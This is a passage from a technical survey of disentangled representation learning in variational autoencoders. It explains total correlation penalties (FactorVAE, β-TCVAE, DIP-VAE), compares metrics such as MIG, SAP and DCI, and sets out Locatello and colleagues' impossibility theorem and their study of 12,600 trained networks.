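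ln [q(z | x) / p(z)] = ln [q(z | x) / q(z)] + ln [q(z) / p(z)].

Averaging both sides over the images and their codes gives

average KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z)) = I(x; z) + KL(q(z) ‖ p(z)).

The first term on the right, I(x; z), is the mutual information between image and code, or how much information the code carries about which image produced it. The second is the distance of the aggregate posterior from the prior. In the capacity experiment, the first term could not exceed 13.5 nats, so the second must have been at least 10.3 nats when the total reached 23.8.

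Matthew Hoffman and Matthew Johnson published this split in 2016. Kim and Mnih use it to explain why a high β blurs reconstructions. Only the second term encourages independence, but β multiplies both terms.

Suppose that a unit has σ = 0.5 for every image, and that its means follow a Gaussian with variance 0.75 over the dataset. Its codes then have a total variance of 0.75 + 0.25 = 1 and match the prior exactly. The second term is zero, but the average KL term is still

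½(0.75 + 0.25 + 1.386 − 1) = 0.69 nats.

The entire penalty, about one bit (0.69 nats), comes from information about the image, because the match to the prior is already perfect. Setting β = 4 raises the penalty to 2.77 nats, which the network can reduce only by discarding some of that information.

Sikka, Zhong and colleagues (2019), in *A Closer Look at Disentangling in β-VAE*, proved that raising β never improves the reconstruction term of an optimally trained model. They also distinguished independence across a dataset from independence within the cloud of latent values inferred for each image. For example, the strength of a lamp and the paleness of a wall may be unrelated across many photographs. But in a single photograph of a bright wall, a weaker lamp would imply paler paint, so the two estimates depend on each other. A higher β favours independence within each cloud, while Sikka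 and colleagues define disentanglement as independence across the dataset. In a linear model with independent sources, they found that the model inferred the sources best at a finite β and less well above it.

### Total correlation

Kim and Mnih wanted to penalise dependence between units without further penalising information about the image. They used total correlation, which the information theorist Satosi Watanabe had introduced in 1960:

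TC(z) = KL(q(z) ‖ q(z₁) q(z₂) … q(z_d)).

The product on the right is the distribution that the codes would have if each of the d units kept its own distribution but was independent of the others. Total correlation is zero only when the units are independent. Despite its name, it measures every kind of statistical dependence, including kinds that an ordinary correlation coefficient misses.

For two Gaussian units with correlation ρ, it has a simple formula:

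TC = −½ ln(1 − ρ²).

If ρ = 0.8, then 1 − ρ² = 0.36 and the total correlation is about 0.51 nats. With only two units, this is how much information each gives about the other. It falls to 0.14 nats at ρ = 0.5 and rises to 1.96 nats at ρ = 0.99.

### FactorVAE

Kim and Mnih's model, FactorVAE, keeps the standard VAE objective and subtracts the total correlation, multiplied by a weight γ (unrelated to the γ in AnnealedVAE):

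E[ln p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z)) − γ TC(z).

Calculating the total correlation directly is impractical, because the aggregate posterior combines one cloud for every training image. Evaluating it at a single code would require a pass through the whole dataset. FactorVAE instead estimates it with a discriminator, a second network that learns to tell real codes from shuffled ones. Each training step works as follows:

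1. The encoder converts a batch of 64 images into codes. These are samples from the aggregate posterior.
2. The encoder converts a second batch, and the program shuffles the values of each unit separately among the images. A shuffled code may combine the first unit's value from one image with the second unit's value from another. Shuffling preserves each unit's distribution but breaks the dependence between units.
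3. The discriminator outputs a probability D that a code is real. The average of ln[D/(1 − D)] over the real codes estimates the total correlation.
4. The program updates the VAE to lower this estimate while still reconstructing the images, and updates the discriminator to distinguish the two kinds of code better.

For instance, if one unit recorded beards and another gender, shuffling would produce many codes for bearded women. Real codes would rarely contain that combination, so the discriminator could use it to identify the shuffled ones. If the units were independent, the best possible discriminator would always output 0.5, and the estimate would be zero. An output of 0.625 for every real code would give an estimate of 0.51 nats, the same as the value for two Gaussian units with a correlation of 0.8.

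The discriminator consistently underestimated the total correlation. The true value still fell during training, and it fell further with a larger γ, so the estimate was good enough to train the VAE to reduce total correlation.

Kim and Mnih compared FactorVAE with β-VAE using a score they designed so that a code ignoring one factor could not get a perfect score. On dSprites, when both models had reconstruction errors of about 45, FactorVAE averaged about 0.82 over ten training runs and β-VAE about 0.73. Both models found position and scale but had difficulty with rotation and shape. On Shapes3D, their best average scores were similar, and FactorVAE had a slightly lower reconstruction error (3,515 against 3,570). Both often failed to separate shape from scale.

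Despite these gains, FactorVAE was not consistently better than β-VAE at modelling the images. On dSprites, the best-scoring FactorVAE had a lower log-likelihood than the best-scoring β-VAE (−51.9 against −46.1), but its newly generated images looked more like the dataset. On Shapes3D, FactorVAE had the higher log-likelihood, but its newly generated images looked less like the dataset than β-VAE's did.

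Kim and Mnih also tried a variant that pulled the aggregate posterior towards the prior instead of penalising total correlation. It scored somewhat lower on dSprites, which suggests that penalising dependence directly has some advantage over matching a particular independent distribution.

### β-TCVAE

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, independently arrived at the same penalty. They split the distance of the aggregate posterior from the prior once more, which gives three terms:

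average KL = I(x; z) + TC(z) + Σⱼ KL(q(zⱼ) ‖ p(zⱼ)).

The last term measures how far each unit's own distribution departs from the prior. The β-TCVAE model multiplies only the total correlation by β and leaves the other two terms at a weight of 1. This is the FactorVAE objective with γ = β − 1.

The two models differ in how they estimate total correlation. β-TCVAE needs no discriminator. It estimates a code's density by summing over the encoder's distributions for the images in the current batch, which always includes the image that produced the code. That image contributes most to the sum because a code usually lies near its own image's distribution and far from the others. Chen and colleagues weight the sum to correct for the image's guaranteed presence. The estimate is biased, but the method adds no setting beyond β.

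Chen and colleagues compared the models on dSprites and on rendered faces using their own measure, the Mutual Information Gap, and found that β-TCVAE generally had the highest median score. When they used fully connected networks on dSprites, FactorVAE did worse than β-VAE, although its objective is equivalent to that of β-TCVAE. Even β-TCVAE was unreliable, since about half of its runs could score poorly.

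On rendered chairs, β-TCVAE also found two properties that β-VAE had missed: the chair's material and the rotation of the legs on swivel chairs. Chen and colleagues suggest that such subtle properties require more information in the code, which β-TCVAE's lighter penalty on information allows. But removing that penalty altogether did not change their results significantly, so it seems to do little harm at its normal weight. *Disentangling Granularity* (2025) still describes the penalty's role in disentangling as controversial.

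The three-way split is still used outside this field's standard datasets. For example, *Agentic Exploration of PDE Spaces using Latent Foundation Models for Parameterized Simulations* (2026) uses it to compress simulations of fluid flow.

### DIP-VAE

*Variational Inference of Disentangled Latent Concepts from Unlabeled Observations* (Kumar, Sattigeri and Balakrishnan, 2017) proposed a simpler penalty. Its model, DIP-VAE (for "disentangled inferred prior"), compares the covariance matrix of the codes with that of a standard Gaussian, in which every variance is 1 and every covariance is 0. It adds the squared differences to the standard VAE's loss, with one weight for the variances and another for the covariances. Calculating the penalty requires only a single batch and no discriminator.

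DIP-VAE-I applies the penalty to the encoder's means, while DIP-VAE-II applies it to the sampled codes, which include the noise. The difference matters when there are more units than factors. DIP-VAE-I pushes the variance of every unit's mean toward 1, so it keeps all units active and may split one factor among several. Under DIP-VAE-II, a unit with μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every image already satisfies the penalty, so the network can leave it unused.

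Kumar and colleagues tested the models on dSprites with the score from the original β-VAE paper and with their own score, SAP. SAP measures how much better the most informative unit predicts each factor than the next best unit does.

| Model | Original β-VAE score (%) | SAP | Reconstruction error per pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard VAE | 81.3 | 0.04 | 0.0017 |
| β-VAE, β = 4 | 80.7 | 0.08 | 0.0032 |
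| β-VAE, β = 60 | 95.7 | 0.55 | 0.0113 |
| DIP-VAE-I | 98.7 | 0.19 | 0.0018 |
| DIP-VAE-II, strong penalty | 98.0 | 0.53 | 0.0079 |

DIP-VAE-II nearly matched the SAP score of the β-VAE with β = 60 and had about 30% less reconstruction error. DIP-VAE-I scored highest on the original β-VAE metric, but its traversals looked less disentangled than those of the β = 60 model, whose images were all hazy blobs.

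The table also weakens the original evidence for β. Higgins and colleagues had reported a 38-point advantage over the standard VAE on the original score. Kumar and colleagues used the same architecture and number of units but found no advantage at β = 4.

Covariance measures only linear dependence, so DIP-VAE's penalty is easier to compute but less thorough than a total correlation penalty. For example, the sine and cosine of a uniformly distributed angle have zero covariance, yet each determines the other up to its sign. A covariance penalty would not penalise a pair of units that encoded them, but a total correlation penalty would. The original β-VAE represented rotation with roughly this kind of pair, so requiring strict independence can discourage a useful code.

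In *Break The Spell of Total Correlation in β-TCVAE*, Chen, Wang and Zou (2022) relaxed the requirement that every unit be independent. They penalised dependence between groups of units but not within a group. After training more than 100,000 models on five datasets, they concluded that requiring every unit to be independent was usually not the best choice.

DIP-VAE-II still serves as a baseline, but it needs tuning for each dataset. In *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation* (2026), the weight on the covariances ranges from 0.01 to 5.

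### Independence without disentanglement

FactorVAE and β-TCVAE penalise dependence between the sampled codes, but researchers normally use the encoder's means as the representation, and these can be much more dependent than the samples. Suppose two units have identical means for every image, with variance 0.5 across images, and each adds independent noise with variance 0.5. The means are perfectly correlated, but the sampled values have a correlation of only 0.5 and a total correlation of 0.14 nats.

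*Revisiting Factorizing Aggregated Posterior in Learning Disentangled Representations* (2020) proves that for Gaussian codes, the total correlation of the means can be arbitrarily high while that of the samples stays bounded. *Challenging Common Assumptions* found this divergence in trained models, where the total correlation of the samples generally fell and that of the means generally rose as the penalties grew stronger.

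Kim and Mnih state that low total correlation is necessary but not sufficient for disentangling independent factors. It is necessary only because they assume the factors are independent. When Chen and colleagues trained on rendered faces whose two pose angles were dependent, they still obtained disentangled codes, but less often.

Low total correlation does not guarantee disentanglement, because a code can achieve it by carrying too little information. If every unit stays at the prior, the total correlation is zero and the code carries no information about the image. The total correlation is also zero if only one unit is active, even if that unit mixes several factors. Kim and Mnih therefore compare models at similar reconstruction errors, but this comparison can't detect every entangled code. For example, the rotated code for head angle and skin brightness has zero total correlation and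 allows reconstructions as good as those from the ideal code.

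## Measuring disentanglement, 2017 onwards

Researchers assess disentanglement by looking at the images the decoder produces or by comparing the code with known factors. Higgins and colleagues did not score models by the correlations between units, because a code can have independent units and still be entangled.

### What latent traversals can show

A latent traversal can make entanglement easy to see, as when one unit changes both size and position. Kim and Mnih consider traversals useful for this purpose but unsuitable for comparing methods. A fair comparison would have to cover many starting images, random seeds and stages of training, and people would have to judge every row by eye. Ten training runs with ten units each, viewed from 20 starting images, already produce 2,000 rows, and a paper has room for only a few.

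Traversals also test only the decoder. They show how the picture changes when a unit changes, but not how the units change when a factor does. If two units both control size, each traversal looks clean, and neither reveals that the other unit also encodes size. Most scores are computed in the opposite direction, from the encoder's output on images with known factors. That is possible on dSprites or Shapes3D, but for CelebA, Kim and Mnih saw no alternative to traversals.

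### Scores that hold one factor constant

Higgins and colleagues used the first widely adopted score to compare β-VAE with its rivals. Later papers call it the BetaVAE score. It works as follows:

1. Pick one factor at random, such as scale.
2. Generate pairs of images that share the same scale and differ at random in everything else.
3. Encode both images in each pair, take the absolute difference between their means in every unit, and average these differences over the pairs.
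4. Repeat this for many batches, and train a linear classifier to name the shared factor from the averaged differences.

The score is the classifier's accuracy. If one unit tracks only scale, its difference is zero whenever the paired images share a scale, which makes scale easy to identify as the shared factor. Higgins and colleagues chose a linear classifier so that it could not disentangle the code by itself. The procedure requires holding one factor constant while varying the rest, which in practice means having a simulator or a dataset that contains every combination of factors.

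Kim and Mnih's β-VAE scored 100% without representing rotation, which shows the metric's main flaw. The model used three units, for horizontal position, vertical position and scale. Suppose that each unit's average difference is 0 when the pairs share its factor and 1 when they don't. If the pairs share a position or a scale, one of the three differences is 0. If they share a rotation, all three are 1, so the classifier can identify rotation by elimination, although the code contains no information about it. A perfect score therefore guarantees only that the code separates all the factors but one.

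The score also depends on how long the classifier trains. Kim and Mnih found that it kept rising with more training steps, so two groups could report different scores for the same latent code.

The FactorVAE score, proposed as a replacement for the β-VAE metric, also holds one factor constant but doesn't use a trained classifier. The researcher encodes a batch of images that share one factor and divides each latent unit's values by that unit's standard deviation over the whole dataset. The unit whose scaled values vary least receives a vote for the shared factor. After many batches, each unit is assigned the factor for which it received the most votes. The score is the share of batches in which this assignment gives the correct factor.

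The model that ignored rotation can no longer score 100%. When the images in a batch share a rotation, all three of its active units vary about as much as usual, so which one varies least is random. Each unit already stands for another factor, so the rule gets every rotation batch wrong, and the model can score at most 75% with four factors.

Chen and colleagues credit the FactorVAE score with detecting units that are not aligned with the factors, which they say the BetaVAE score cannot do. But it detects only some of them. Consider again the code for head angle a and skin brightness s, this time rotated by 30 degrees:

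u = 0.87a + 0.5s

v = −0.5a + 0.87s

Among images that share a head angle, u has a variance of 0.25 and v a variance of 0.75. Among images that share a brightness, these values swap. The unit that varies less always identifies the shared factor, so the code scores 100% even though each unit mixes both factors. The score drops to chance only when the rotation is near 45 degrees, where the two variances are nearly equal.

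Kim and Mnih acknowledge two other limits. The score needs images that share one factor while the others vary freely, and a dataset with missing combinations may not provide them. The score is also unsuitable for factors that depend on each other.

### Scores that compare the two best units

Chen and colleagues' Mutual Information Gap (MIG) does not require control over the images, only the factor values for each of them. For each factor, it finds the two units that carry the most information about that factor, subtracts the smaller amount from the larger, and divides by the factor's entropy:

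gap = [I(best unit; factor) − I(second-best unit; factor)] / H(factor).

No code can carry more information about a factor than the factor's entropy H, so dividing the gap by H keeps it between 0 and 1. MIG is the average of this normalized gap over all factors.

Horizontal position in dSprites has 32 equally likely values, so its entropy is ln 32, or 3.47 nats. If the best unit carries 2.8 nats of information about position and the next carries 0.3, the gap is (2.8 − 0.3)/3.47 = 0.72. Chen and colleagues subtract the second-best unit's information because a rotated code spreads information about each factor over several units. Without the subtraction, the score would be 0.81 however much information the second unit carried. In the 30-degree example, u carries about 0.69 nats about the head angle and v about 0.14. If a researcher sorted the angles into 20 equal groups, with an entropy of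 3.0 nats, the gap would be less than 0.25.

Mutual information is hard to estimate, and researchers do it in different ways. Chen and colleagues used the noisy codes for the whole dataset. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations and their Evaluation* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) used the encoder's means for 10,000 images and sorted each unit's values into 20 bins. MIG values from different papers may therefore not be comparable.

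The gap has a more basic problem with circular factors. Suppose a shape can take 40 equally spaced angles, and one unit records the sine of the angle and another the cosine. Each unit alone carries 3.03 of the 3.69 nats of information about the angle, because it usually narrows the angle to two candidates. Together they give the angle exactly, and a person who knows the rule can read it off. But the two units carry equal information, so the gap for rotation is 0, the same as for a code with no information about rotation.

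The SAP score, which Kumar and colleagues introduced with DIP-VAE, measures how well each unit predicts a factor instead of how much information they share. For each factor with a continuous range, it fits a straight line from each unit to the factor and subtracts the second-best unit's share of explained variance from the best unit's. For discrete factors it uses a classifier. SAP needs the same labels as MIG, but a straight line misses relationships that mutual information would detect. The linear fit also makes the score for a circular factor arbitrary. If the angle runs from 0 to 360 degrees, a unit that records its sine explains about 60% of the variance and a unit that records its cosine explains almost none, so the gap is about 0.6. If the same two units recorded the sine and cosine of the angle minus 45 degrees, they would do about equally well and the gap would be close to 0.

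### Scores that examine each unit

MIG and SAP assess whether one unit or several record each factor, but they do not penalise a unit for recording several factors. In 2018, Cian Eastwood and Christopher Williams measured these two properties separately in DCI, a set of three scores for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness.

The researcher trains a model to predict each factor from all the units at once and notes how important each unit is to each prediction. The result is a table of importances with a row for every unit and a column for every factor. To find a unit's disentanglement, the researcher divides its row by the row's total and calculates

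D = 1 − H/ln K,

where H is the entropy of the row and K is the number of factors. A unit that matters for one factor has an entropy of zero and scores 1. A unit that matters equally for all K factors scores 0. The overall score is an average that gives more weight to the more important units. Completeness applies the same calculation to the columns, and so measures whether each factor depends on a single unit. Informativeness is the error of the predictions.

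The disentanglement score can be lenient. With five factors, a unit that matters equally for two of them still scores 1 − 0.69/1.61 = 0.57. The score also doesn't measure whether the code records every factor, so papers need to report informativeness as well. The importances also depend on the predictor. Eastwood and Williams used lasso regression (a linear method that sets small weights to zero) or random forests, while Locatello and colleagues used gradient-boosted trees, with 10,000 labelled images for training and 5,000 for testing.

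Modularity, which Karl Ridgeway and Michael Mozer also published in 2018, measures the same property of each unit using mutual information. It finds the factor about which the unit carries the most information, then divides the unit's information about each other factor by that maximum. The penalty is the average of the squared ratios, and squaring makes it small. If a unit carries 2 nats about scale, 1 nat about shape and nothing about three other factors, its penalty is (1/2)²/4, or 0.06, and it scores 0.94. Their separate explicitness score measures whether a simple classifier can recover the factors.

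Two artificial codes show how much the choice of score matters. In the first, two units encode rotation, one as its sine and the other as its cosine. In the second, a single unit encodes both shape and scale, using 18 ordered levels for the combinations of three shapes and six scales. The table applies the definitions to both codes, assuming five factors, ten units and, for each remaining factor, one unit that encodes it perfectly.

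| Score | Rotation in two units | Shape and scale in one unit |
|---|---|---|
| BetaVAE | 100% | 100% |
| FactorVAE | 100% | 80% |
| MIG | 0 for rotation | 1 for both factors |
| SAP | 0 to 0.6 for rotation | Higher for shape than for scale |
| DCI disentanglement | 1 for both units | 0.57 for the unit |
| DCI completeness | 0.70 for rotation | 1 for both factors |
| Modularity | 1 for both units | 0.91 for the unit |

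By the usual definition, the second code is the more entangled one. MIG nevertheless gives it full marks and gives the rotation pair nothing.

### Letting a factor occupy several units

Whether the rotation pair should score zero depends on what disentanglement means. *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations* (Higgins, Amos and colleagues, 2018), from DeepMind, proposed a definition that does not involve counting units. It starts from symmetry transformations, which change some properties of the world and leave others alone. Moving an apple from a table to a bag changes its position, but it is still an apple. In mathematics, a set of transformations that can be combined and undone is called a group.

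"Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations" (2018) gives the example of a grid containing one object, which can move horizontally, move vertically or change colour in steps around a circle of hues. An object that leaves one edge reappears at the opposite edge. The group of these changes splits into three subgroups, for horizontal movement, vertical movement and colour. A code is disentangled with respect to this split if it divides into separate subspaces, each of which changes under one subgroup and stays the same under the others. A subspace can have any number of dimensions and any choice of axes.

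Higgins and colleagues encode the grid as six numbers, a sine and cosine pair for each of the three properties. If the grid is 12 cells wide, one step to the right rotates the first pair by 30 degrees and leaves the other four numbers unchanged. After 12 steps, both the pair and the object are back where they began. Higgins and colleagues call such a code linearly disentangled because a fixed matrix carries out each transformation. It could make it easier for an agent to learn to predict the effects of its actions.

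Existing models did not learn this circular code. When Higgins and colleagues trained an AnnealedVAE on the grid images, it used one unit each for horizontal position, vertical position and colour. The leftmost and rightmost cells are neighbours in this world, but the unit for horizontal position placed them at opposite ends of its range.

The definition also rules out some separations that seem natural, such as giving rotation about each of the three axes in space its own part of the code. These rotations are not independent transformations, because turning an object by 90 degrees about one axis and then about another leaves it in a different orientation from turning it in the opposite order. The definition therefore places all three in one subspace, which can still be separate from colour.

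The main difficulty is choosing how to split the group, since the same group can often be divided in several ways. A code with diagonal axes for position is disentangled if position counts as one property, but entangled if horizontal and vertical movement count separately. Some splits mix position with colour. Higgins and colleagues assume that the world has a natural split and that the researcher knows it. They suggest that an agent could discover the split by acting and observing what stays the same, but leave the method to later work. *Symmetry-Based Disentangled Representation Learning requires Interaction with Environments* (2019) argues that such interaction is necessary. If so, a VAE trained on a fixed set of unrelated images could not learn a representation that meets the definition.

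*Quantifying and Learning Linear Symmetry-Based Disentanglement* (2020) aimed to make the linear version of the definition measurable, and *Symmetry-Based Representations for Artificial and Biological General Intelligence* (2022) restated the general definition with the same freedom over dimensions and axes. The standard scores have not changed to allow this freedom. Higgins and colleagues noted that most of them assumed one unit per factor, and MIG and SAP still do.

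### How far the scores agree

The scores' different definitions would matter less if they ranked trained models in the same order. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* tested this by applying six scores to thousands of VAEs on seven datasets. All the scores except Modularity were correlated. The correlations were strong on dSprites and two of its variants, one with coloured shapes and one with patches of Edvard Munch's *The Scream* as background, but only mild on the other datasets. The most strongly correlated pairs were BetaVAE with FactorVAE, and MIG with DCI disentanglement.

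The 2020 journal version by Locatello and colleagues added an eighth dataset and a seventh score, the Interventional Robustness Score, which measures how much a unit's value changes when the factors it should ignore change. This score agreed poorly with the others.

The close match between MIG and DCI disentanglement is surprising, because they penalise different faults. Locatello and colleagues investigated it by splitting the calculation of each score into two steps, first estimating how strongly each unit relates to each factor, then reducing the resulting table to one number. When they applied each score's second step to the same table, MIG and SAP agreed closely with DCI completeness and less closely with DCI disentanglement. Completeness and disentanglement tend to occur together in trained VAEs, which more often match units to factors one to one, or mix many with many, than encode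 several factors in a single unit. Other kinds of model might not have this tendency, and MIG and DCI disentanglement could then disagree.

The estimation method also affects the results. For one model trained on Shapes3D, object colour and size appeared to be the most entangled factors based on importances from gradient-boosted trees, but viewing angle and wall colour appeared most entangled based on the mutual information table. Changing the table could also change which models ranked highest.

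Locatello and colleagues published traversals from a FactorVAE and a DIP-VAE-I, both trained on Shapes3D. They judged the models about equally disentangled by eye, with the DIP-VAE-I perhaps slightly better.

| Model | MIG | DCI disentanglement |
|---|---|---|
| FactorVAE | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| DIP-VAE-I | 0.33 | 0.94 |

The ranking of FactorVAE and DIP-VAE-I depends on which metric is reported. FactorVAE scores twice as high as DIP-VAE-I on MIG, but DIP-VAE-I scores higher on DCI disentanglement. A plausible reason is that DIP-VAE-I tends to split a factor among several units, which lowers MIG but not DCI disentanglement.

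Locatello and colleagues recommend the DCI calculation, ideally with both kinds of table. They found that scores computed from 10,000 images were stable when repeated, while scores from 100 images were much less stable. Every score in the comparison requires labels, which limits its usefulness, including for choosing models, because someone who has thousands of labelled images could have used them for training.

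### Critiques and replacements up to 2026

It is hard to tell which score is right by comparing trained models, since nobody knows how disentangled each model really is. In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by using a formula to build codes directly from known factors, so any wrong score was due to the metric itself. They concentrated on DCI disentanglement and two measures common in research on recovering hidden factors, the mean correlation coefficient (MCC) and R². MCC pairs each factor with one unit and averages the correlations. R² is the share of the factors' variance that a predictor can explain from the whole code.

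Every score failed in some common setting. When the factors were strongly correlated, MCC rose as high as 0.97 for a code that mixed all the factors, because any unit that follows one factor then follows the others. MCC also stayed at 1.0 when a code kept only one of ten factors, since it scores only the pairs it can match. DCI disentanglement was instead too low for moderately mixed codes, falling almost to zero, which made them hard to tell from useless ones.

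Joshi and colleagues included the sine and cosine code among their tests. Its MCC was about 0.85, although the two units determine the factor completely, and MCC fell to about 0.65 when ten units shared each factor. DCI disentanglement stayed near 1. But when every unit was a linear mixture of the factors, DCI rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 units per factor to about 0.80 with ten, so a larger code can score higher on DCI without being more disentangled.

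Small samples also inflate the scores. MCC reached 0.83 on pure noise when there were only twice as many images as units. Joshi and colleagues show that this false score grows at least in proportion to √(2 ln m / n), for m units and n images. The expression is only 0.02 for ten units and 10,000 images, as in the study by Locatello and colleagues, so the problem mainly affects large codes and small sets of labels. Joshi and colleagues recommend scoring a random code of the same size as a baseline.

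Joshi and colleagues also found that none of the scores they tested accounted for redundancy among the listed factors. In an electrical circuit, for example, voltage equals current times resistance, so a code that records current and resistance loses nothing by omitting voltage. The same problem could arise with images whenever a dataset's makers list a property that follows from two others. The tests did not cover noisy encoders or discrete factors, both of which occur in VAEs trained on dSprites, so the sizes of these errors may differ there.

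Researchers have continued to propose replacements. *Enhancing Interpretability in Generative Modeling* (2025) extends SAP into a Linear Disentanglement Score, which gives a unit credit either for following one factor or for being independent of all of them. The score still detects only linear dependence and requires the true factors. *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation* proposes a separation index that can be calculated without the true factors, but describes it as a proxy that does not establish whether the units match the causes of the data. Maziarka, Nowak and colleagues had already warned in *On the Relationship Between Disentanglement and Multi-Task Learning* (2021) that label-free scores based on correlation can miss complex dependence and often fail on large codes.

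None of these proposals has displaced the scores of 2018. Maziarka and colleagues reported FactorVAE, MIG, SAP and DCI scores, and *Bridging Compositional and Distributional Semantics* (2025), a survey of autoencoders for language, still lists the BetaVAE score, MIG and DCI disentanglement among the commonly used metrics. Practice differs in the neighbouring fields of nonlinear ICA and causal representation learning, where Joshi and colleagues reviewed 62 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 and found that 25 used MCC, nine used R², two used DCI and none used MIG.

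Papers also adapt the definitions, so the same name can refer to different measurements. *Variational Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2025) reports a "MIG" that compares how much information two blocks of units carry about a label, whereas the original metric compares two single units. Because this information is hard to estimate, the paper uses two estimators, which gave different values but ranked the methods consistently. *The Trade-off Between Covariate Dependence and Latent Structure in Representation Learning* (2026) calculates DCI disentanglement from lasso weights, and only for the units that its model was meant to align with known variables.

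*GDLAM* (2026), a paper on codes for robot actions, reports Modularity, MIG and DCI for seven factors, six describing the movement of the robot's hand and one its grip. It scores groups of units instead of single units. Its model has four groups, while each competing model with an undivided code is treated as a single group. A single group that records several factors cannot score well on Modularity or DCI disentanglement, even if its individual units separate those factors well, so part of any advantage on these two scores comes from the grouping.

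## The impossibility theorem and the study of 12,000 models, 2019

By 2018, researchers had designed at least six versions of the VAE to separate factors without labels, and most had tested theirs with their own network and their own score. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, which Francesco Locatello, Stefan Bauer and colleagues presented at a conference in 2019, proves that no method can separate the factors of arbitrary data from unlabelled examples alone. It also reports an experiment on more than 12,000 networks, in which the random starting point of training often mattered as much as the choice of method.

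### The theorem and its proof

Let z be a set of d factors, with d at least 2, that are continuous and independent, so that their joint density is a product: p(z) = p(z₁)p(z₂)…p(z_d). Locatello and colleagues proved that there are infinitely many functions f that convert z into a new set of factors f(z) such that:

- f is reversible, and the new factors have the same range of values as the old ones
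- f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z, so the new factors are also independent
- ∂fᵢ/∂zⱼ ≠ 0 for every i and j almost everywhere, so a change in any old factor changes all the new ones.

Suppose a decoder generates images from the old factors. A second decoder could use the inverse of f to convert the new factors back to the old ones, then generate the same images with the same probabilities. A method that uses only the images can't determine which decoder produced them, even with an infinite number of images. If its code is disentangled with respect to the old factors, it is completely entangled with respect to the new ones.

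The proof constructs f in four steps:

1. Replace each factor with the probability of a value no higher than its own. The results are independent and uniform between 0 and 1.
2. Convert each uniform value into the corresponding value of a standard Gaussian.
3. Multiply the Gaussians by an orthogonal matrix A (a rotation or reflection) that has no zero entries. The results are still independent standard Gaussians.
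4. Reverse step 2 and then step 1.

By the chain rule, ∂fᵢ/∂zⱼ equals the matrix entry Aᵢⱼ multiplied and divided by slopes that are almost never zero, so the derivative is almost never zero either. Infinitely many matrices are suitable, and each gives a different f.

For example, if two factors are already uniform between 0 and 1, step 1 leaves them unchanged. Rotating their Gaussian versions, a and s, by 45 degrees gives 0.71a − 0.71s and 0.71a + 0.71s.

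| Old factors | As Gaussians | After rotation | New factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| (0.9, 0.5) | (1.28, 0) | (0.91, 0.91) | (0.82, 0.82) |
| (0.9, 0.9) | (1.28, 1.28) | (0, 1.81) | (0.5, 0.97) |

Only the first old factor changes between the first two rows, but both new factors change. Suppose the old factors are a spot's horizontal position and brightness. Raising the first new factor from 0.5 to 0.82 while the second stays at 0.5 changes the old factors from (0.5, 0.5) to about (0.74, 0.26), so the spot moves right and dims. A person would call this entangled. But the new factors are as independent and uniform as the old ones, and they account for the images equally well.

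The factors must be made Gaussian before they are rotated because rotating the uniform factors directly would turn their square into a diamond, where the two coordinates are dependent. This step also shows why the theorem covers more than the familiar case of rotating a Gaussian code. Linear ICA can find the right axes when the factors are not Gaussian, but their being non-Gaussian no longer helps once the mixing can be nonlinear, because a nonlinear function can make any continuous factor Gaussian and then change it back.

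The theorem as stated does not cover factors with a fixed list of values, such as those of dSprites. But the same ambiguity arises in dSprites, because it contains every combination of values exactly once, so reassigning the combinations to the images in any order leaves the distribution unchanged.

### The earlier result in nonlinear ICA

Specialists in ICA had known of the difficulty for two decades. Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1998), in *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis*, showed that if the mixing function can take any form, there are always infinitely many solutions, and explained how to construct families of them. A journal version followed in 1999.

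*Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) describes an absurd consequence of looking only for independence. For any two random variables, some function of both is independent of the first. For example, take people's height and weight, and rank each person's weight among people of the same height. At every height, the ranks run evenly from lowest to highest, so the rank is independent of height. A method that looks only for independence could therefore accept height and this rank as the hidden sources. It could equally well accept weight and the rank of each person's height among people of the same weight. With images, it could accept the brightness of a single pixel as a factor.

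Locatello and colleagues credit this earlier work and say the main novelty of their theorem is the explicit construction of two completely entangled sets of factors that have the same distribution.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem still allows a network to disentangle a particular dataset. It applies to arbitrary data and to methods that don't favour any of the solutions that fit equally well, but real networks learn some of these solutions more readily than others. For example, a decoder for the new factors has to undo f before it can draw the spot, which may make it harder to learn. The separate noise on each of a VAE's latent units can also favour some axes over others.

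A preference of this kind is an inductive bias, and Locatello and colleagues argue that success requires one in both the model and the data. The model must favour some solutions over others, and the data must be such that the favoured solutions match the true factors. The successes on dSprites are therefore compatible with the theorem, but independence alone can't explain them.

Additional information can also remove the ambiguity. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Morioka (2023) review versions of nonlinear ICA that recover the sources using the order of the data in time or another observed variable.

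### Training 12,600 networks

Locatello and colleagues trained β-VAE, AnnealedVAE, FactorVAE, β-TCVAE and both forms of DIP-VAE at six regularisation strengths each, such as β = 1, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 16 for β-VAE. They repeated every setting with 50 random seeds, which determine the network's initial weights and other random choices in training. The seven datasets were dSprites, three variants of it (with random colours, noisy backgrounds or patches of *The Scream*), Cars3D, SmallNORB and Shapes3D. In total, they trained 6 × 6 × 50 × 7 = 12,600 networks. Repeating the experiment would take about two and a half years on a single graphics processor of the type they used.

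All the networks had the same convolutional architecture with ten latent units, and were trained with the same optimiser for 300,000 steps. The group fixed the regularisation strengths before seeing the results. This made the comparison between methods much more controlled than in earlier papers, where the networks often differed as well as the objectives. The group released its code and more than 10,000 of the trained networks, which later researchers used to test their own explanations.

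Locatello and colleagues acknowledge that their fixed design might have missed strengths at which a method would have done better. Kumar and colleagues, for instance, had obtained their best β-VAE scores on dSprites at β = 60, far above this study's limit of 16. β-TCVAE ran with batches of 64 images instead of the original 2,048, although its designers had reported that small batches did little harm. The datasets were mostly synthetic and had only a few independent factors, so the results provide little evidence about photographs in which factors are correlated.

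### How much depends on the seed

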